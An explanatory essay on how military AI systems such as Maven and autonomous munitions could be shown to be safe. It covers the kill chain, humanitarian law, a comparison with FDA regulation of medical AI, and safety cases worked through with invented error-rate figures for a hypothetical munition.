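# Safety assurance for military AI: what weapons-related systems would have to show

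## What military AI does, and what assurance means

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, drafting plans, keeping units supplied or guiding a weapon to its target. The term has no settled definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, uses "AI" as a catch-all for techniques that let computers solve complex problems that previously only human thinking could solve. Most of the systems now in the news use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

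Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a weapon, safety means avoiding unintended harm, such as a strike on a bus, a school or friendly troops. Destroying an enemy tank as intended is not a safety failure. Safety engineers call a system state that can lead to unintended harm a hazard. For example, an armed munition whose software has labelled a tractor as a tank is in a hazardous state, even if it then flies past the tractor.

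### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the "kill chain". Fixing and tracking both establish what and where the target is, so the sequence can be described more plainly in five steps: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. Militaries can use AI in all five.

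Finding means detecting something that might be a target. The best-known American tool for this is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises. Maven runs image-recognition models over satellite pictures and highlights the ones an analyst should look at. It also cross-references military databases with open sources such as social media, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

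Air Force doctrine divides identification into three levels: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, what its operators intend. An image recogniser mostly helps with the type. It can label a shape "tank", but staff need other evidence to tell whose tank it is and whether the crew is trying to surrender. Identification can also lapse if the sensors lose the target, and staff may then have to fix its position again, or even find it again.

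Staff then check the target against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this decision step can be the longest because it has so many requirements. Maven matches munitions to targets and sends the request up the chain of command. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) states that developers rarely build safeguards for weighing civilian harm into these systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible.

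In the strike itself, an operator normally receives an order, confirms that the target is hostile and releases the weapon. AI can prepare and transmit the order or, in an autonomous weapon, take over the operator's role. After the strike, sensors record its effects and staff decide whether to attack again. Maven also does some of this assessment.

The Air Force plans most strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. When a target turns up during the day's operations, staff run through the same steps faster, sometimes within minutes. AI shortens the time further. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds while humans keep the final decision. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the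 performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison shows a large gain in efficiency, but it gives no rate of wrongly chosen targets for either cell. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran in February 2026, and that the count reached 13,000 after a month.

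### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though governments still dispute the exact wording. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a *New York Times* account based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. According to that account, operators directed the drone, and its image-recognition software then selected the target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the onboard computer was a commercial Nvidia module, which the company does not sell in Russia but resellers offer. The account comes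 from one side in the war, and the wreckage is better evidence of what the drone carried than of what its software did in the last minute.

Not all autonomous weapons use AI, as Anews points out in an explainer on the United Nations talks about these weapons. Warships have for decades carried radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles by preset criteria, because no sailor could react in time. Some definitions even include land mines, which need no software. In the 1980s, the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could engage aircraft and missiles automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. They relied on expert systems, which follow rules written by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count these as an early form of AI, though many people today would not. "Autonomous" describes what a weapon does after activation, while AI is one way of building it. Machine learning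 makes such a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, but a weapon with simple rules can also hit the wrong target.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Maven, the obvious example, had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe such systems by six functions: they take in many kinds of data, generate insights for individual users, let users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that carry out a decision, share a common store of knowledge, and connect directly to existing systems. Only some of this concerns targets, and their case studies are about ammunition resupply and planning air sorties.

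Militaries have recently begun using language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply, to help with planning. The US Army's research laboratory is experimenting with COA-GPT, named after "course of action", the military term for a candidate plan. Leaders can draw on a shared map to show what they want, and the system generates options for them to compare. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a military press release, describes a trial of the tool at a large exercise in California in July 2026. According to the release, the tool will allow planning in seconds, but the release includes no measurements of how good the plans are.

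A single product can combine these kinds of system. Anthropic's language model Claude runs within Maven, where it helps to coordinate the other modules but does not recommend targets, according to the *Economist* journalist Shashank Joshi, cited by Defense One. It makes a complicated system easier to operate. An error by Claude could still matter, for instance if it left a warning out of a summary, but the harm would reach the battlefield through several people and several other programs. In an autonomous weapon, a software error can lead directly to an explosion.

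### An invented munition

One example will recur in what follows, and it is invented. It describes no actual product.

A small winged munition might, for example, circle over a 10 km by 10 km area for up to 30 minutes, using a camera and an image recogniser trained to find armoured vehicles. Before launch, the crew chooses between two settings. In the first, the munition sends an operator an image of each vehicle it flags and strikes only if the operator approves. This is known as having a human in the loop. In the second, it strikes without an operator's approval.

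The airframe, camera, recogniser and warhead are the same in both settings, but in the first the recogniser works as decision support, and in the second the munition is an autonomous weapon. In the second setting, the crew knows the area and the type of target, but not which vehicle the munition will hit, or exactly when or where. An area of a hundred square kilometres can hold villages, farms and a main road, and within half an hour a bus that was nowhere near when the crew pressed the button can drive into it.

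### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all these systems. Three of its rules are the most directly relevant to what a safe weapon would have to do.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The hypothetical munition must therefore do more than recognise armour, because armoured ambulances are protected from attack.

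Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but attacking it is likely to harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the commander anticipates. An attack on a tank may therefore be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a full hospital.

Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not what it seemed.

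All three duties fall on people. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible whatever technology they use and however autonomous it is. Assurance therefore has to establish whether a commander can meet those duties when using a given system.

### Testing, verification, validation, assurance

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and recording what it does. The results can support verification, which checks that the system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

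Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the specification of the invented munition requires the recogniser to flag at least 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and to mislabel no more than 1 per cent of other vehicles. The developers test it on thousands of labelled photographs, it achieves exactly those rates, and verification is complete. Now a crew launches the munition over an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, and the camera captures each of them once. The recogniser will flag about 9.5 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about two in three alerts will be wrong. An operator who approves each strike would have to reject about 20 requests to strike civilian vehicles. If the munition strikes without approval and meets the vehicles in random order, it is about twice as likely to destroy a civilian vehicle as an armoured one. The recogniser still meets its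 specification, because the specification did not account for how rare the targets would be.

This is the favorable case, in which the error rates from the photographs hold up in the air. Often they will not. Probasco reports that soldiers working with Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. This is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The developers were close at hand and improved the algorithm, but the fix also depended on soldiers who were looking at the output and could tell that something was wrong. When a munition strikes by itself, nobody is in a position to notice such a problem until after the strike.

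Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a battlefield, with its changing terrain and its civilians who come and go, and they conclude that simulations cannot fully reproduce one either. They think traditional testing methods need adapting, and reject the more radical view of some in the field that such testing no longer suits systems this complex. Testing, in their view, also has to continue through the whole life of a system, including after each software update. The Maven exercises, which ran on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, lend some support to both views, because they exposed a fault through quick iteration and repeated testing with real users. It is doubtful how far this lesson carries over to a weapon that acts alone, since each fault that a crew discovers in the field may already have killed someone.

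The Iran war illustrates the gap between verification and validation. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed. Even if they are right, that addresses only verification. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab, on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Bloomberg's reporting on a Pentagon investigation, summarised in the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Humans kept the final decision, and the reporting does not establish that any AI system chose the school. Software that passes on a wrong record can still meet its specification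 in full, and testing the software alone with correct records would not reveal the problem. Validation would have to cover the databases, the people and the pace at which they work.

Assurance covers a stated use and does not carry over when that use changes. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey cite this change as grounds for a fresh legal review. The same reasoning applies to safety evidence, since a system's good score at sorting video for an analyst is little evidence of how well it would pick targets for a strike. Assurance also requires a written argument, which engineers call a safety case, that connects the test results to the claim that the system is safe enough and deals openly with the conditions that nobody tested.

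Finally, someone independent of the developer must be able to examine the evidence. Much of the material is secret for good reason, so this can be a test office with the right clearances rather than the public, provided that it can see the data, repeat the tests and refuse approval. A developer's own report of a 95 per cent score does not amount to assurance if nobody else can examine the test photographs.

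## Why military AI is classed as high-stakes alongside healthcare

A use of AI is high-stakes if an error could cause severe, irreversible harm. The stakes are higher still if the harm would fall on people who never accepted the risk, or if there is too little time to catch the error before it takes effect. These factors are all matters of degree, and they depend on how the software is used. For example, the image recogniser in the invented munition would be harmless in an app that identifies vehicles at a tank museum.

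Engineers use an older and narrower term, "safety-critical." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an article on safety cases for advanced AI, uses the computer scientist John Knight's definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people or do significant damage to property. This definition considers only the severity of a failure. It makes the most capable general-purpose AI models safety-critical in some of their uses.

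### The published reasons

Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence*, compare the military with healthcare. Soldiers and emergency doctors both make quick decisions that change lives, work under great stress, rely on protocols and hold "dominion over life and death". They concede that the aims differ, since armies want effective force and hospitals want healthy patients. They propose that healthcare adopt and extend the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But these principles state intentions, and the fact that the Pentagon wrote them early is little evidence of how its weapons perform.

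Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give a different reason, which is the difficulty of checking opaque systems. Most modern AI is opaque, meaning neither its users nor its developers can see how it gets from an input to an output. They name medicine and the military as fields where researchers push especially hard for explainable systems, because opaque systems there may do safety-critical work.

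OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, group the fields more loosely. They forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" without human review, and the areas include housing, education and insurance as well as medicine and national security. An action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. Refusing a loan can qualify, so this sense of "high-stakes" is much wider than the one used here. OpenAI's separate *Principles for National Security Partnerships* single out the use of force as a critical category of high-stakes decision.

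### The argument, tried on three systems

The argument behind these statements is roughly that errors in these fields kill people, who cannot be compensated, and that the people using the system often cannot check its output in time. Anyone who wants to use such a system should therefore provide more evidence beforehand than the maker of a film recommender does.

How well this holds depends on the system. Three examples are software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, the invented munition, and a planning tool that forecasts how much ammunition each artillery battery will need and schedules the trucks.

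Military AI is classed as high-stakes alongside healthcare because errors in both can kill. A missed tumour can become untreatable, and a munition that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle can kill everyone aboard. An error in an ammunition forecast usually means a half-empty truck. It could also leave a battery without shells during an attack, but several people stand between the forecast and that outcome, and any of them can radio to report the problem.

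It is a mistake to call all military AI high-stakes. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems into decision support, weapons, support for operations and office administration, and argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. They want people to name the system they are debating and avoid the word "AI" as far as possible.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) proposes a two-part test for deciding which systems need extra oversight. First, the system cannot function without machine learning, and the machine learning brings its own risks, such as misidentified targets or performance that decays after fielding. Second, at least one function that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. The munition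 meets both conditions in either setting, because an operator's approval does not exempt it. The ammunition tool does not meet the second. The test works well as a first filter, but it sorts systems by their role in an attack rather than by expected harm, so it would miss the rare supply failure that kills people. It would also miss a badly designed weapon that runs on handwritten rules instead of machine learning.

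The obvious reply to the first premise is that people also kill by mistake. Radiologists miss tumours and soldiers fire on the wrong vehicle, so an AI system that sometimes kills the wrong person may still be the better choice. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, which applies just war theory to weapons development, accepts this point and calls for testing that compares an AI component with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. For the munition, testers would compare how often crews using it hit civilian vehicles with how often crews without it do so in similar terrain.

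However, an average error rate doesn't show how many errors happen at once. Oniani and colleagues observe that a faulty medical algorithm could do more harm than any one physician, because many hospitals would use it and make the same error. Weapons have this problem too. If a hundred crews each watch a different road, one crew may misjudge an unfamiliar type of bus, and commanders can then warn the others. A hundred munitions with the same recogniser may all misjudge that bus on the same afternoon. Even if the recogniser had a lower error rate than the crews over a year, it could make far more errors in a single day.

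A stronger version of the reply is that AI would spare civilians. Better identification should mean fewer wrong targets, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead. OpenAI makes a cautious form of this claim, without figures, when it writes that AI may help people who decide on the use of force to act with greater precision and less error.

Suppose a staff working by hand strikes 100 targets a week and 10 per cent of the strikes are wrong. With AI the error rate falls to 5 per cent, but the staff now strikes 400 targets a week, so the number of wrong strikes doubles from 10 to 20 a week. If the force would have struck the same 400 targets anyway, over four weeks, then AI has cut the total from 40 wrong strikes to 20. If the extra 300 strikes happened only because AI made them easy, civilians are worse off. To tell these cases apart, one needs an error rate and some idea of what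 the force would have done without AI, as well as a count of targets such as O'Connor's for the Iran war. The claim that AI will spare civilians may prove true of particular weapons, but it needs testing and is not a reason to require less testing.

Society lets makers sell most products first and leaves the courts to deal with harm afterwards. An injured buyer gets money, and the prospect of paying makes manufacturers careful. This works tolerably when money can restore most of what the buyer lost, but badly when someone dies, because the dead cannot be compensated. In war the deterrent is also weak, because a family in a bombed village can seldom sue a foreign army or its suppliers. Since remedies after the harm do so little, more of the protection has to come before it.

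The premise that errors are irreversible fits munitions best, because a munition's error becomes final when it detonates. Doctors can still correct a misread scan for a while, since a second reader or the next scan may catch the tumour before it spreads. The army can usually correct a late delivery by sending another truck.

**Users cannot check in time.** Wood and Rebera give the example of a security service whose opaque recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat. Somebody looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. The same error could lead straight to a strike if it occurred in an autonomous weapon that had flown out of radio range, or in the munition when it needs no approval.

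A radiologist usually has minutes to look at a marked scan and can ask a colleague, and an officer planning ammunition supply has hours and can count the shells, but an operator with a munition circling overhead may have seconds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the scenario of a weapon that relies on faulty sensors to select a target while its operator cannot override it in time. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes another danger, which has no close medical equivalent. When the AI systems of two opposing forces react to each other, a small accident can grow into a cycle of attack and counterattack before any human intervenes.

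**More evidence is owed.** The first three premises are factual, but this last step also needs the moral principle that people who impose a grave risk on others must be able to justify it to them. That duty is heaviest towards people who neither agreed to the risk nor gain from it, such as the passengers on the bus. A patient has agreed to the scan and stands to gain from it, and even when a patient is unconscious and can't agree, the doctors act for her benefit. Soldiers have accepted some danger, arguably including danger from their own side's equipment.

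*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* reaches a similar conclusion from just war theory. It argues that a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but must test each weapon rigorously and review whether the weapon can comply with international law before deploying it. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) argues from engineering that AI-enabled weapons belong in the highest risk category because they are safety-critical and non-deterministic, meaning they can behave differently in the same situation. She prefers strict testing to an outright ban because civilians use AI so widely.

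An army could gather the evidence in stages. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* cites a proposal for "graded autonomy", in which a system takes on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step, as doctors in training do. An army could field the munition for its first year only in the setting where an operator approves each strike. Every request that the operator rightly rejected would be a recorded error that hurt nobody. The record would miss errors that operators approved by mistake, but it would still be much better evidence than photographs alone.

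### What US rules ask of medical AI

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a civilian agency, decides whether a company may sell it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For the highest-risk class, a company needs extensive data from trials on people, a factory inspection before approval and yearly reports afterwards, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that objects to the cost of these rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter regulation of AI, stresses that such clinical testing shows whether a product works at all and whether it does harm.

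Most medical AI instead goes through a shorter route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This often requires no new clinical trial. The tumour-marking software might qualify based on how its results on a set of stored scans compare with those of an earlier product. The medical standard that people cite as a model for weapons makers, the one set for devices like heart valves, is therefore stricter than what much of the AI in hospitals has to meet in practice.

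Updates are a particular difficulty for machine learning because developers keep retraining their models. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, what result will count as a pass, and an assessment of the risks. The company may then make those changes without a new application. For example, if the plan covers retraining tumour software for another brand of scanner, the company can release the retrained version once it passes the agreed tests. If the company wants the software to start recommending treatment, it has to go back to the FDA.

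A medical device manufacturer's duties continue after sale. When it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to report this to the FDA, or five working days in some urgent cases. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database.

The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, has suggested considering review before sale and reporting afterwards for high-risk AI in general. Part of the US military already works under such rules. The U.S. Army's *New FDA guidance on artificial intelligence* describes how the Army's medical researchers prepare for FDA requirements on AI in drug development. Valeria Sena-Weltin, an Army regulatory scientist, explains that giving a model more decision-making power requires more documentation. The Army therefore has to satisfy an agency outside the Pentagon when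 it develops a vaccine, but not when it develops a munition.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Some of the differences lie in the activity itself, and no reform would remove them.

A clinical trial assumes that future patients will resemble the people in the trial. Diseases change, but not in a deliberate effort to defeat the software. An enemy will use camouflage, decoys and jamming to do exactly that, and has most reason to use them against the weapons that work best. The terrain changes as well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, and that repeated tuning for the test sites can add to the problem. Trial results for a weapon therefore stay valid for less time than those for a drug, and an army has to know when they no longer apply.

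A weapon is also meant to do harm. A drug's benefits and risks mostly fall on the same patient, so a regulator can weigh one against the other for her, whereas the munition benefits one side and puts other people at risk. Testers also can't run a randomised trial in which real families drive through the search area, so they have to use dummies, empty vehicles and simulation. Cummings argues from the record of self-driving cars that simulation alone will miss hidden faults, and she calls on governments to build physical ranges for testing military AI.

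Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons than for hospital software. Publishing the errors a medical system tends to make would help doctors avoid them, but an enemy could use a list of the vehicles that a weapon's recognition system confuses to disguise its tanks. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests that states publish how they assess such weapons without disclosing the technical details. Outsiders could then judge the procedure, but not whether it was applied honestly to a particular weapon.

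Other differences are political choices. No outside agency like the FDA has to approve an army's weapons. TIME describes how the US military manages dangerous equipment internally, by regulating the technology, the people who use it and their units. A sailor, for example, has to pass courses and oral examinations before steering a ship. In one respect these controls go further than the FDA's, since the FDA does not examine radiologists. But the organisation that wants the weapon also decides whether the evidence for it is good enough. States have a duty to review whether new weapons are lawful, but they generally conduct these reviews themselves.

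Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and state that no binding standards govern how nations design, validate or deploy military AI. This is too sweeping if it includes the law of war, which binds every army whatever its software, but more plausible if it refers only to technical standards for AI. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for a new review after changes to a model, but they found that it does not define which updates are substantial enough to require it. The maker of the tumour software, by contrast, has to settle that question with the FDA in advance.

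The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, does not apply to systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation is an army or a private company (Article 2(3)). According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. International humanitarian law governs how a commander may attack, but it does not set error rates or prescribe test files.

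The exclusion depends largely on the word "exclusively". If a company sells a freight-planning program to supermarkets and to an army, the civilian product stays within the Act, but an ammunition tool built for the army alone falls outside it, as does the munition. The exclusion is based on a system's purpose regardless of its stakes, so it covers both the munition and the ammunition tool, although only the munition clearly meets the criteria for high stakes.

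### The argument that delay also costs lives

Testing delays the protection a useful system could provide, which is an old complaint in medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion piece, blames the FDA for keeping beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, from American patients. It also notes that more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988 for access to experimental treatments. The AIDS case is powerful partly because the protesters were asking to take a risk themselves. When an army asks for faster approval of a munition, many of the people who would bear the risk of haste live where it would be used, and nobody asks for their consent.

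The Pentagon has turned the argument from delay into policy for counter-drone systems, which detect drones and in many cases jam them or shoot them down. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a memorandum Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires approval authorities to treat delays as operational risks. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to what appears to be the Pentagon's announcement as printed by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. If an authority has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The announcement adds that the memorandum does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety.

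In January 2026, the Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, issued an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. An article from Air University, an Air Force institution, quotes the advisory's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed to drones. This finding supports action, but the problem it identifies is confusion over policy, which clearer rules can fix without any reduction in testing.

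Some of the memorandum's measures save time while losing little evidence. Passive sensors and other equipment that is not a weapon will not need extensive legal review, which is consistent with the criteria for high stakes. ExecutiveGov reports that the services must use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. They also must not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The difficulty is judging what counts as a "material change". For example, if a contractor retrains the software that distinguishes drones from light aircraft, someone has to decide whether the old review still applies.

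Other measures change the pressure on reviewers. Reviewers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. A reviewer who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force. In a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, described in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording that risk is reasonable, but reviewers have a motive to approve if they know that every refusal will go to the task force, while a hasty approval will attract attention only if something goes wrong.

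Whether fielding a weapon early saves lives depends on estimates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a counter-drone gun needs three more months of testing, that drones kill one person a month at the base it would protect, and that the gun would stop them all. Three people would die during the wait. Suppose the remaining tests would also reveal whether the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down an airliner with 150 people aboard within those three months. If the chance of such a fault is 1 per cent, early use would cause 1.5 deaths on average, and the army should field the gun now. If the chance is 5 per cent, early use would cause 7.5 deaths on average, and the army should wait. The break-even point is 2 per cent. The army needs test results to judge whether the chance is above or below that, so the argument from delay is no substitute for testing, though it can help the army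 decide when further testing is no longer worth the wait.

Counter-drone systems come out better in this calculation than the munition does. Shooting down a drone kills nobody aboard it, and the memorandum mainly concerns bases in the United States, where the soldiers exposed to stray rounds are also the people the gun protects. The munition flies over the villages of people it does not protect. A 10-day review that suits a known jammer at an air base would be poor support for a new weapon that chooses its own targets over those villages.

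*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes a security dilemma, in which one state's new weapons make a rival feel less safe, so it hurries to field its own. Software makes this worse because nobody can see from the outside how much AI a weapon contains, so each side may assume the worst. If both then cut testing to avoid falling behind, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons.

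## Stating the safety claim and arguing for it

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a weapon needs a specific safety claim to judge and reasons to believe it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power provide both in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that regulators often base their approvals on safety cases.

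### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For example, a 95 per cent score on photographs supports a claim about performance on flights over farmland only if somebody shows that the photographs resemble what the camera will record there. The argument is easy to leave out because a good test score looks as if it needs no explanation.

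"The munition is safe" is too vague to be a useful claim. A better one specifies the event to avoid, its maximum rate and the unit for that rate, such as per vehicle or per flight. The unit matters a great deal. For the invented munition, an error rate of 1 per cent per civilian vehicle meant a wrong strike on about two in three flights without approval, and a commander can judge what a launch is likely to do only from the per-flight figure.

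The engineers next specify the operating conditions, such as terrain, weather and traffic, under which the claim is meant to hold, and then list the hazards. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component and ask what would happen if it failed. For the munition, the hazards include a tractor that the recogniser labels as a tank, a navigation error that takes the munition outside its area, and an abort command that never arrives. The munition could also strike an armoured ambulance or a friendly tank without any recogniser error, because both are armoured vehicles.

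Machine learning makes hazards harder to list. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, attributes this to developers generally having no full specification of how a learned model should behave, and to the opaque way the model reaches its outputs. Adelard therefore recommends analysing the whole system, including its users, before the AI component. It also excludes models that keep learning in use, because a developer would have to show that every possible change was safe, which is infeasible in most cases. For the same reason, the munition's recogniser will stay fixed between approved updates.

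### A short case for the munition

Suppose the top claim is that the munition strikes protected people, civilian vehicles or friendly forces on no more than 1 flight in 1,000 in the stated conditions. All figures in this example are invented.

We can work out how accurate the recogniser has to be by assuming that it flags 95 per cent of armoured vehicles, that the munition meets vehicles in random order, and that it dives at the first one flagged. Over the original area, with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the recogniser could mislabel no more than about one civilian vehicle in 200,000, but its specification allowed one in 100. If the army launches only over areas with at most 20 civilian vehicles, the limit rises to about one in 2,000. If an operator also has to approve each strike and rejects nine out of ten wrong requests, the limit rises to about one in 200, which the original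 specification still doesn't meet.

These calculations assume the tanks are there. If all 10 have left before the munition arrives, only civilian vehicles remain for it to flag. A recogniser that mislabels one in 2,000 civilian vehicles will then lead to a wrong strike on about 1 flight in 100, ten times the claimed rate. The crew must either confirm shortly before launch that the tanks are present, or use a recogniser accurate enough for an area without tanks, one that mislabels no more than one in 20,000 civilian vehicles. Demonstrating a rate that low takes a very large number of tests.

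The top claim then breaks down into smaller ones that different people can check.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The images cover the vehicles, seasons, viewing angles and damage that the conditions allow | An audit of the images against a list, including local buses and farm machinery | The enemy has begun to disguise its tanks |
| Recogniser | It mislabels no more than the permitted share of civilian vehicles | Tests on images the developers never saw, then flights over empty vehicles | One unfamiliar type of bus may cause most of the errors |
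| Limits | The munition does not strike outside its area or after 30 minutes | Tests of the software that enforces the limits, including under jamming | Jamming may give the munition a false position |
| Operator | Operators reject at least nine in ten wrong requests | Trials with ordinary crews, at a realistic pace, with planted errors | A picture that misleads the recogniser may also mislead a person |
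| Maintenance | Every munition carries the approved model and a working camera | Version checks before launch and inspections after storage | A lens may cloud between inspections |

Engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim may be false. Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each defeater or admit that it stands. Khlaaf and Myers West cite defeaters as an established reply to the complaint that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and look only for evidence that supports their claims.

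The operator's defeater is serious because the calculation treated her errors as unrelated to the recogniser's. Suppose the recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 200, and she rejects nine out of ten ordinary mistakes but only half of the blurred images that the recogniser actually gets wrong. The rate of wrong strikes then rises from 1 flight in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The top claim would be false even if each row of the table passed its own test.

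These error rates don't cover the ambulance or the friendly tank, which need separate claims, for example that the army has cleared its own armour from the area and that no medical evacuation route crosses it. An operator who has to approve each attack may notice a red cross on the side of a vehicle. In the setting without approval, safety in these cases depends entirely on where and when the crew launches, and a candid developer might conclude that the safety case for that setting holds only on a few kinds of terrain.

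The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps developers fill in the rows on data and the recogniser. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages. Developers first establish what the wider system needs from the learned component, then turn those needs into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. They justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explain how they chose and trained the model. They then verify the model on data not used to develop it, and finally check that it works inside the real system. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

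For the munition, the third stage would require someone to justify having, say, 4,000 pictures of tanks and 30 of local buses. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements that the system's designers supply. If the designers set the wrong rate or forgot about ambulances, a team can follow all six stages and still produce an unsafe weapon.

### How the US standard ranks risk

American military programmes rank risk using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A standards catalogue lists a revision called Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current edition. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E in a supplement to its safety rules dated 1 May. According to slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024. The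 slides outline two successor editions, which would follow if the Pentagon agrees.

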